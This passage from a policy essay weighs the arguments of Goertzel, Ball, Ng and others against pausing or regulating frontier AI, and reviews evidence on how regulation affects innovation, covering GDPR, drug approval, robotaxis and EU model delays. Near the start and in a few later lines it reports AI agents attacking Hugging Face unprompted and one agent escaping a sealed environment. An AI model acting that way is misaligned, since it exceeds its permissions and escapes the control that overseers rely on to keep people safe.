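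Goertzel's own essay now counts against his view of that chance. He suggested that a system would need creativity, an ability to handle novel situations, sustained reasoning and "some sort of agency" to be a real autonomous threat. The models of 2026 can reason at length, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone choosing that target for them. He also wrote that an AGI capable of creative leaps could devise horrifying chemical weapons, and that such a system could be years rather than decades away. Part of his disagreement with the letter's signatories was therefore about when the danger would come.

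Goertzel's tone had changed by September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) granted that the industry was "proceeding without adequate care" and that there were real risks. His main objection was now that sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

### Vague harms and concrete benefits

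Goertzel would pause a technology if its downsides were "clear, certain, and imminent" and its upsides few or indistinct. He gave portable nuclear bombs and engineered pathogens as examples of direct risks. Certainty is a very demanding condition, though. Most people would close a bridge if engineers gave it a 30 per cent chance of collapsing.

Goertzel based his view on the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle." Under this principle, people should judge risks by the available science, count the opportunities that a restriction would sacrifice, and keep measures proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. More's principle is milder than Goertzel's condition because it does not require near certainty, so a small chance of an enormous harm could justify a proportionate restriction.

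The complaint that the harms were vague was fair in 2023 but is less fair now, after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery of flaws in widely used cryptography. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio said that governments might be nearing a turning point on regulation, and he cited recent safety incidents and warnings from insiders (The News International, *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift*, 2026).

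The benefits were also less concrete than Goertzel suggested. Cancer and child hunger are real, but a cure for cancer by a superhuman AGI was as hypothetical in 2023 as human extinction. He compared present suffering with a forecast of disaster, when he should have compared the forecast benefits with the forecast harms. He also quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who put the chance that people will die at perhaps 10 per cent if we build AGI and 100 per cent if we don't. But a pause does not mean never building AGI, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no descendants, unlike deaths from old age at different times.

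### The cost of a year's delay

Delay can still cost lives. Suppose that a new treatment would give each of 50,000 patients a year one extra year of healthy life, and that it has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it arrives a year late, the first year's patients miss it, while later patients still get it. The expected loss is:

patients per year × benefit per patient × chance of success × years of delay

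= 50,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 25,000 years of healthy life

The true loss would be smaller if some of the first year's patients lived long enough to benefit from the delayed treatment. It is harder to estimate how much delay a rule on AI would cause.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, helps to show this. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (Insilico Medicine, September 2026), on 9 September the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before a company applies for approval. Insilico found the drug with AI and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, so patients might get the drug in 2029 or 2030.

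| Part of the wait | How far more capable AI could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | Potentially a great deal, by proposing candidates and ranking them |
| Planning the trial and finding patients | Somewhat, by searching records and drafting documents |
| Watching how patients respond | Very little, since doctors must wait to see whether the scarring slows |
| Official review | Somewhat, by preparing and checking the evidence |

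A pause on training more powerful models would hardly delay rentosertib, because the molecule already exists and its trial would take just as long. It could delay a drug that nobody has found yet. If a one-year pause slowed the search for such a drug by only four months, because chemists could keep using existing models, the expected loss would fall from 25,000 healthy years to about 8,300. Across a hundred similar drugs, though, there would be a serious loss of more than 800,000 healthy years.

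Goertzel used a far larger number, writing that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to ageing, which comes to nearly 24 million in six months. A six-month pause would lead to that many deaths only if AGI could end all those deaths immediately and the pause delayed AGI by the full six months. If AGI had a 20 per cent chance of preventing a tenth of them, the expected number of deaths from the same delay would be about 475,000.

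That is still a huge number, but the possible loss from not pausing is more than eight billion lives. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be justified if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 17,000. People who take extinction seriously will find a reduction of that size easy to believe. Estimates of the medical benefits cannot resolve their disagreement with people who think a pause would achieve nothing.

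### Learning from technology in use

Goertzel's example of social adaptation was unemployment. He expected a new kind of economy to emerge if machines did all the work, but he thought nobody could design it while development of the machines was paused. Bronwyn Howell, who studies the regulation of new technologies, makes a similar point in the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell 2024). She recalls the rule that a man with a flag must walk in front of a motor car. Its supporters were thinking of runaway horses, although an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the man, so they were unprepared for fast cars when the rule ended.

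This argument is persuasive for changes that people can see and correct as they happen, which may well include changes to jobs. It is less persuasive for dangers that appear before release. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, and releasing those models to learn more could have helped criminals exploit the weaknesses. The six-month pause proposed in the letter would also have left existing systems in service, so society could have spent that time adapting to GPT-4.

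Howell also cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with the many uses of AI that year. A count gives a chatbot's wrong answer the same weight as an agent's escape from a sealed computing environment. Low incident counts are good evidence about common harms but provide little evidence about rare, severe ones.

Instead of a pause, Goertzel proposed developing AI under open and democratic governance, in the tradition of Linux and Wikipedia, and teaching it human values through work in education, medicine, science and the arts. He wrote that SingularityNET and related projects could run huge AI systems with "no centralized controller, owner or regulator". That would make it harder for one company to seize power, but also harder to stop a dangerous system. When an agent escaped in September 2026, OpenAI could halt its own training, but nobody could give that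 order on a network without a controller. Goertzel acknowledged that badly designed decentralisation can produce chaos.

Governance has not kept up of its own accord since then, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* pointed out.

### Whether everyone would comply

Goertzel thought it impossible to get every country and company to obey a moratorium. He argued that bans on nuclear tests and biological weapons work as well as they do because these technologies give governments little immediate economic benefit, whereas AI gives them a lot. He thought China could overtake the United States. He also quoted the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who warned that a halt would hide the work from the public and leave the strongest AI with the most secretive people.

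In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

Perfect compliance is too strict a standard, since speed limits save lives even though many drivers break them. Controls should be judged by how much damage the remaining violators could do. As long as training a leading model still takes a large data centre, inspectors could leave most people alone. Hodak's objection applies better to stricter proposals, such as the draft treaty's limit of 16 leading chips outside monitored facilities. It will also become more serious if better algorithms allow smaller groups to train dangerous models.

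The talks between the United States and China give some idea of what rival governments will accept. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). When they met in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight results, one of them about AI. The two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but it found no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

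On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the promise as covering "any military decisions", and then as covering the much narrower "major military actions".

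| Commitment | Written down? | Would it limit AI capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, in September | No |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, in September | No |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Only in Bessent's prepared remarks | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Not in any statement released after the talks | No, it would limit a use |

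The last entry in the middle column comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

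After three meetings, the published commitments included no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties. Goertzel's doubts about a worldwide halt look justified for now. But neither government has tried and failed to verify a limit. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If each government cites the other as a reason not to restrain its own companies, predicting that nobody will comply makes compliance less likely.

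The enforcement problem also matters less for some rules than for others. A country that pauses AI development alone may lose its lead, but it loses much less by requiring incident reports or better security, and it gets some of the benefit whatever its rivals do.

### Locking in poor rules

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects much more from AI than Goertzel expected from language models in 2023. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He thought an AI was unlikely to turn on humanity, but he took the wider dangers seriously. He opposed most regulation because it "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

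One of Ball's examples was AI that learns new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by letting a model process far more text at once, which would change the regulator's task very little. Or they might let the model update its own weights as it works, so that it would change after officials had tested and approved it. A law written for the first design would fit the second badly. Ball also worried that rules might damage open-source AI, a possible safeguard against a few companies becoming too powerful, though he allowed that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible.

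Ball has changed his mind about particular laws. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, which is now the state's frontier law. SB 53 did somewhat less than the earlier bill. Ball had also tried o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and concluded that superhuman mathematics was close. He predicted that existing methods could solve the Riemann hypothesis. He still expected SB 53's compute threshold to "age really poorly".

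His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that governments that wait for a clear view of the risk may act too late. He added that early rules let officials learn from experience, and that AI may never be stable enough for there to be a perfect time to regulate. Ball answered that governments are bad at being proactive, and that being 60 or 70 per cent confident in a forecast is not enough to justify imposing a policy on many people. That seems a good reason to give early rules an expiry date, but a weaker reason to have no early rules, because inaction can also create path dependency, for instance when a developer publishes a powerful model's weights.

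Ball made an exception for cryptography, where mathematics gave governments a precise reason to prepare for quantum computers. He could not have known that the post-quantum standards would also withstand the weaknesses announced in December 2026, which makes his example stronger. But the standards' success supports early preparation more than early prohibition, because new standards mostly give people something safer to use, whereas a pause stops people from doing something.

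### Competition and regulatory capture

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, discussed the pause letter with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and summarised their case against a pause in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023). They thought a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to competition and innovation. They also thought six months would make little difference because they expected AGI to take decades. This last point weakens their case, because it implies that a six-month pause would also sacrifice fairly little innovation.

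The effect on competition depends on the rule. A limit on capability stops the leading companies at a certain level while smaller rivals catch up, so it may narrow the gap. Licensing tends to widen the gap because much of its cost is fixed. If a licence cost $5 million a year, it would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million a year to spend, but 0.05 per cent of the budget of a company with $10 billion.

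Howell fears that only very rich companies could comply, and that much of the innovation from students and hobbyists would disappear. She also wonders whether such rules create an informal insurance fund, since a rich company can pay for any damage.

Large companies might also welcome rules that exclude competitors. When an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture. Goertzel suspected in 2023 that some signatories of the pause letter wanted time to catch up, and he pointed out that Elon Musk had recently directed Twitter to buy large numbers of AI chips while calling for a halt.

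Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers by exempting them. California's compute threshold, for example, is high enough that a small start-up would have no compliance costs. The start-up could still suffer if a larger developer responded to the law by no longer publishing models the start-up used.

A sponsor's motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is sound, because a company can benefit from a law that also protects the public. A better test is whether the rule would restrict its sponsor at least as much as smaller rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period does fairly well on this test, since it would apply to Anthropic and the few other developers of frontier models. It is easier to favour one company with secret criteria applied at officials' discretion, as in the US framework of 2026, than with a published threshold.

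Howell would rely more on laws that deal with harm afterwards, such as those on negligence and defective products. These laws avoid most of the cost of prior approval, and they work well when victims can identify someone who can pay. Ball, though sceptical about regulation, joked "I look forward to suing them" about terrorists liable for a pandemic, to show that such laws are little use in extreme cases.

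### Which rules the objections count against

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted human-level AI by 2029, explained in a statement published by Singularity Group (2023) why he had not signed the pause letter. He called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical and expected those who paused to fall behind. He also cited AI's benefits to medicine, education and renewable energy. The vagueness was a drafting fault, which lawmakers have since avoided by basing thresholds on the number of training operations, though a precise threshold can still be the wrong one. Kurzweil preferred "tailored" safety measures but named none, which made his alternative vaguer than the rule he rejected. One tailored measure would be a security requirement for models that can help design pathogens, and this would also regulate capabilities.

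A newer objection concerns the purpose of a pause. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). A pause with a specified programme of safety research would answer Patel's question, but would not necessarily address his concern about takeover.

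| Objection | What it counts against | What could survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are too weak to be dangerous | Any control on their capabilities | Nothing, if it were still true |
| Benefits would arrive later | A pause or slow licensing | Disclosure, or testing during development |
| A pause has no clear purpose | An open-ended pause | A pause tied to particular safety work |
| Rivals abroad would not comply | A halt in one country | Incident reports and security duties |
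| The trigger is vague or will age | Badly designed capability rules | Measurable triggers that officials must review |
| Early rules are hard to undo | Detailed rules for systems nobody has built | Simple rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them |
| Compliance favours large companies | Licensing with high fixed costs | Duties that exempt small developers |
| Existing law can handle the harm | Most new rules, whatever their trigger | Liability, where someone can pay |

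Only the first and last objections come close to opposing all new controls, and evidence from 2026 has undermined the first. The opponents mostly accept some restrictions. Ball supported California's law, Kurzweil wanted narrower measures, and Ng wanted the AI community to work on bias and the concentration of power. Even in 2023, Goertzel's principle allowed bans on a language model that demonstrably turned its users into murderers, or a 3D printer made for printing bombs. Desdemona therefore went further than its creator's published argument when it said in Geneva that it did not believe in limitations.

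## Whether regulation has slowed useful technology

Opponents of early control predict that it would make useful technology scarcer or delay it. Economists have tested similar predictions about older rules and often found losses, but the size of the losses depends heavily on what they compared. There is less evidence about AI, and very little of it concerns rules on capabilities.

### What counts as a loss

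The claim that a rule "limits beneficial development" can mean at least four things, and each requires its own comparison.

| Possible loss | What researchers count | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer products | Launches and withdrawals | Similar products that the rule does not cover |
| Later products | Days between launches in two markets | The same product in a market without the rule |
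| Less investment | Deals and money | Similar companies elsewhere, before and after the rule |
| Effort moved elsewhere | Products or patents of each type | The mix before the rule, or among companies just outside it |

None of these measures shows whether the lost development was beneficial. For example, if a law removes a torch app that secretly sells its users' locations, the number of apps falls, but few people will miss that app.

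Many studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group that it doesn't. Suppose monthly investment deals fall from 100 to 90 in Europe after a new law and rise from 100 to 110 in the United States. Europe then has 18 per cent fewer deals than if it had followed the American trend (90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.82). This is a fair estimate of the law's effect only if Europe would otherwise have followed that trend and the law did not move deals to the United States. If ten deals simply moved, Europe lost 10 per cent, and the estimate is nearly double the actual loss.

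### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, governs how companies collect and use personal data. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied its effect on venture investment, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, and by about 31 per cent for ventures that relied more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a shift of deals to the United States probably doesn't explain the whole fall. But the data cover less than a year of enforcement, and the effects were larger in the first six months than afterwards.

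In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) separated American investors from European ones. They found that EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.63 per cent. For EU investors, the estimated fall was 12.98 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Some American investors kept investing in Europe by joining deals led by Europeans, and joint deals became about 37 per cent more likely. Two of the four researchers acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group.

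The largest reported loss is in mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the law also discouraged apps that people would have used. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the value they got from apps.

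Janßen and colleagues partly acknowledge a serious weakness in these numbers. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so it is hard to find apps the law didn't affect. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and probably overestimated the number of apps the law removed. Apple's App Store offers a rough check. According to *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), the number of apps there did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell by about a tenth over the following quarters. It had fallen by a similar amount before the law. If the GDPR had made a third of all apps unviable, Apple's store should have lost more than a tenth of its apps.

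Janßen and colleagues also report some direct evidence from a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The true shares may be higher because the survey missed developers who had left the business. The law almost certainly led developers to remove some apps, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

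*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that weekly visits had fallen by 4.88 per cent after three months and by 10.02 per cent after 18. The smallest sites lost most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors or use. The decline deepened with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline, so a study of an AI law in its first months could miss much of the effect.

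The benefits are harder to establish. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law, but this partly continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of tracking in mobile apps, warns that its comparison cannot show whether the law caused any change.

The GDPR is a better guide to the effects of regulating AI use broadly than to the effects of regulating frontier models. It applied to millions of small developers who had to work out for themselves what it required, whereas a compute threshold applies to a handful of large companies.

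### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to test whether firms innovate less when growth would bring new duties.

They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ for other reasons, so they also looked at how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Such a rise normally leads firms to innovate more, but the response was much weaker among firms just below the threshold, which suggests that these firms were avoiding growth.

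Aghion and colleagues used an economic model fitted to these data to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, leaving the economy about 2 per cent smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. The estimate does not count what workers gain from the duties.

The losses were confined to incremental patents. A firm that expects to pay for crossing a regulatory threshold has little reason to cross it for a minor improvement, but a major invention may still be worth the cost. If AI developers behave similarly, a compute threshold would discourage modest models just above it more than very ambitious ones. That would be bad for safety, because the ambitious models are the ones that worry advocates of control.

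The analogy is limited because the French duties depend on a firm's size, whatever it makes, while a compute threshold applies to each model. California's extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million are closer to the French case, although few companies will keep their revenue below that level to avoid publishing a safety plan.

### Drug approval

Governments regulated medicines before sale long before they considered doing so for AI. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had since fallen by more than half, and he concluded that the requirement had cost patients more than it saved them.

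A before-and-after comparison counts the effects of other changes as effects of the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas added a comparison with Britain, which for most of the period did not require proof that drugs worked. They found that the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline would probably have happened without the law, but the British decline did not account for a substantial part of it.

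Delay has also prevented serious harm. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. It was already on sale in many other countries, where it caused severe malformations in thousands of children, but comparatively few American children were affected. Kelsey acted under the older safety law, so the episode supports checking safety before sale but doesn't show that the stricter rules of 1962 did more good than harm.

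Later reforms sped up drug approval but kept the requirement. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. Part of the old delay had come from a shortage of staff rather than from the tests. An AI licensing office with too few experts would cause similar delays.

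### Driverless cars after a crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and a second agency decides whether those cars may carry paying passengers. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In San Francisco, it could not charge for driverless rides around the clock until August 2023. Arizona requires much less of such companies, so California's permits may have delayed the service in San Francisco. But Waymo chose Phoenix partly because its wide, dry streets are easier to drive on, and it would probably have reached San Francisco later anyway.

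In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped on top of her, then tried to pull over and dragged her another 20 feet (Axios, *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*, 2023). On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the agency accused Cruise of failing to disclose the attempt to pull over. Cruise replied that it had given the agency the full video.

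Cruise stopped its robotaxis across the country, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. Regulation alone doesn't explain the failure, because Waymo operated under the same permit system and kept growing. In August 2026, California approved Waymo's expansion around San Francisco and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

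Three months later, on 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits and barred its cars from the state's freeways (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones, and the agency called them an "imminent hazard" (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*). Because the order applied only to freeways, the public lost much less than it would have under a full suspension.

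Europe had no comparable public service in September 2025, only pilots and demonstrations, according to Euronews (2025). This may be partly because of European rules, and partly because most leading companies are American or Chinese.

California's driverless car permits are the kind of correctable decision that David Collingridge recommended, since the DMV can withdraw them in a day and restore them later. The same approach could work for an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights are already public. Driverless cars also tend to fail visibly and in one place, while a dangerous AI capability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

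### Rules that help a product reach the market

Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. The international standard ISO 10218 began allowing people and robots to share a workspace in 2006, and the Danish company Universal Robots sold its first lightweight "collaborative" arm in 2008. In 2016 another specification set limits on how hard a robot may press or strike 29 areas of the body. A factory could then measure the force and show an inspector or insurer that its robot met the limits. By 2023 collaborative robots made up about a tenth of new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

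This history suggests, but doesn't prove, that standards opened a market. The first sales came eight years before the detailed limits, and the robots were also becoming cheaper and easier to program. Because the standards are international, there is no obvious country where the robots were sold without the standards in place.

Medical devices provide better evidence that unclear rules can slow a technology. In a 2017 study of high-risk devices in the United States, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to enter a new category waited about 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer for approval than the second. The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approval became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines on what companies had to show about a device. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they did not have enough money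 to wait.

Walking humanoids may now be in a similar position because their standard is still being written. A maker that doesn't know what a certifier will accept may delay building or build the wrong machine. For AI models, a vague duty to be "safe" could cause more delay than a demanding test that developers can read in advance.

### AI models that reached Europe late

The best evidence on delayed AI products is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, a total of 68 cases. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage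 of computing power.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. *AI at Risk in the EU* similarly blames member states' contradictory interpretations of the GDPR rather than the law itself. Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the data reached either market late, possibly because the rules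 had become clearer or companies had become better at complying.

The worst delay for access to the leading model involved Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, while the model ranked as the most capable in the world, although European developers could use it through its programming interface from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, far more than the average. GovAI judged the causes of delays from public sources, which can include companies' own explanations, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for delays.

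### A ban that lasted four weeks

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI addressed them. This gave researchers an unusual test, and several compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with users elsewhere to estimate what programmers lost.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that developers who belonged to an organisation became 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reported less dramatic results. It studied more than 36,000 users over the four working days before and after the ban. Experienced developers' overall output did not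 change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because they had been spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (2025), which used a matched sample of developers, found that Italian developers' productivity was 6.4 per cent lower during Italy's ChatGPT ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Italians could still use other AI coding tools or get around the block, so these studies do not measure the effect of losing all access to AI. ChatGPT was also far weaker then. A ban on today's models would probably reduce productivity much more, because developers now rely on AI for much larger tasks.

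Italy's ban removed ChatGPT when people already had it, whereas a pause on training would have withheld its successor. GitHub records cannot show what Italian programmers would have done with that successor.

### Forecasts of what the AI Act will cost

The best-known figure for the cost of the EU AI Act is a think tank's forecast. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. The forecast relied on a study that the research institute CEPS wrote for the Commission, but CEPS publicly rejected the forecast.

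CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that CEPS's study had estimated compliance costs of 17 per cent for a high-risk AI system, but Mueller appeared to have applied this to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that only about 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk, which alone would reduce Mueller's estimate from €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. The 17 per cent was also based on a company that did none of the work the law required, such as checking that its system was accurate. If companies already did half of that work, the estimate would fall to about €1.6 billion.

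The €31 billion figure appears again in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. Bonefeld-Dahl argues that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules. That may well be true, but her members would benefit from lighter rules, and the €31 billion figure is still only an estimate.

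Official estimates of compliance costs can also be too low. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission first put companies' maximum costs at €10,000 and later conceded that several of its estimates might be underestimates. CEPS had estimated that a company would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the quality management system that high-risk providers need.

Niestadt also reports the Commission's forecast that its proposed amendments to the Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. These are costs of training staff and complying with rules on how AI is used, so they provide little evidence about the burden of the Act's capability rules.

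Companies describe effects of regulation that such sums leave out. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, draw on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Participants spoke of avoiding high-risk products, longer development and sceptical investors, although compliance could also be a competitive advantage. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these effects are. Hajikhani, in *Europe's AI challenge is not regulation*, cites a study for the Commission that found a shortage of usable data was a bigger obstacle than regulation, though part of that shortage is data that companies cannot legally use.

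Researchers cannot yet measure the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because most of those duties do not apply until December 2027. Even then, a few very large deals could skew investment totals enough to make a law look disastrous or harmless. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that IT infrastructure received 65.21 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 27.8 per cent when the data covered just EU member states. Most of the higher figure came from a single combination of investor and country.

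### From existing products to future capabilities

No published study appears to have measured whether California's frontier law has slowed AI development. The law has been in force for less than a year, and its design makes any effect hard to measure because developers normally offer the same frontier model in all 50 states, which leaves no unaffected state for comparison. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) takes the usual approach to studying state laws, comparing candidates' use of AI-made content before and after their own state's law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. It can make that comparison because each election belongs to one state.

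The French study suggests another test. If compute thresholds discourage development, an unusual number of models should be trained with slightly fewer than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, just as French firms stop at 49 employees. Researchers would need reliable records to check this, because developers make the first measurement themselves and may want to avoid the duties.

The clearest loss from a rule targeting frontier models came when the US export-control order against Anthropic cut users off from two models for 19 days. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

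Capability rules could hold back useful technology less than the older cases suggest, because they cover few companies and can leave existing products alone. They could also hold it back more, because a language model is used in thousands of other products, and a late model delays everything that depends on it. The app study also offers some support for Ben Goertzel's side. If new apps that would have succeeded disappeared almost as often as those that would have failed, regulators are unlikely to know which unbuilt AI models would have been valuable.

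Avoided harms are even harder to count than lost products. We know roughly how much harm Kelsey's caution prevented because other countries sold thalidomide and recorded the results. Comparing countries could also work for an AI harm that stays within one country, such as biased hiring, but not for a stolen model that can help attack computers anywhere, because a country with strict rules would suffer alongside a country with none.
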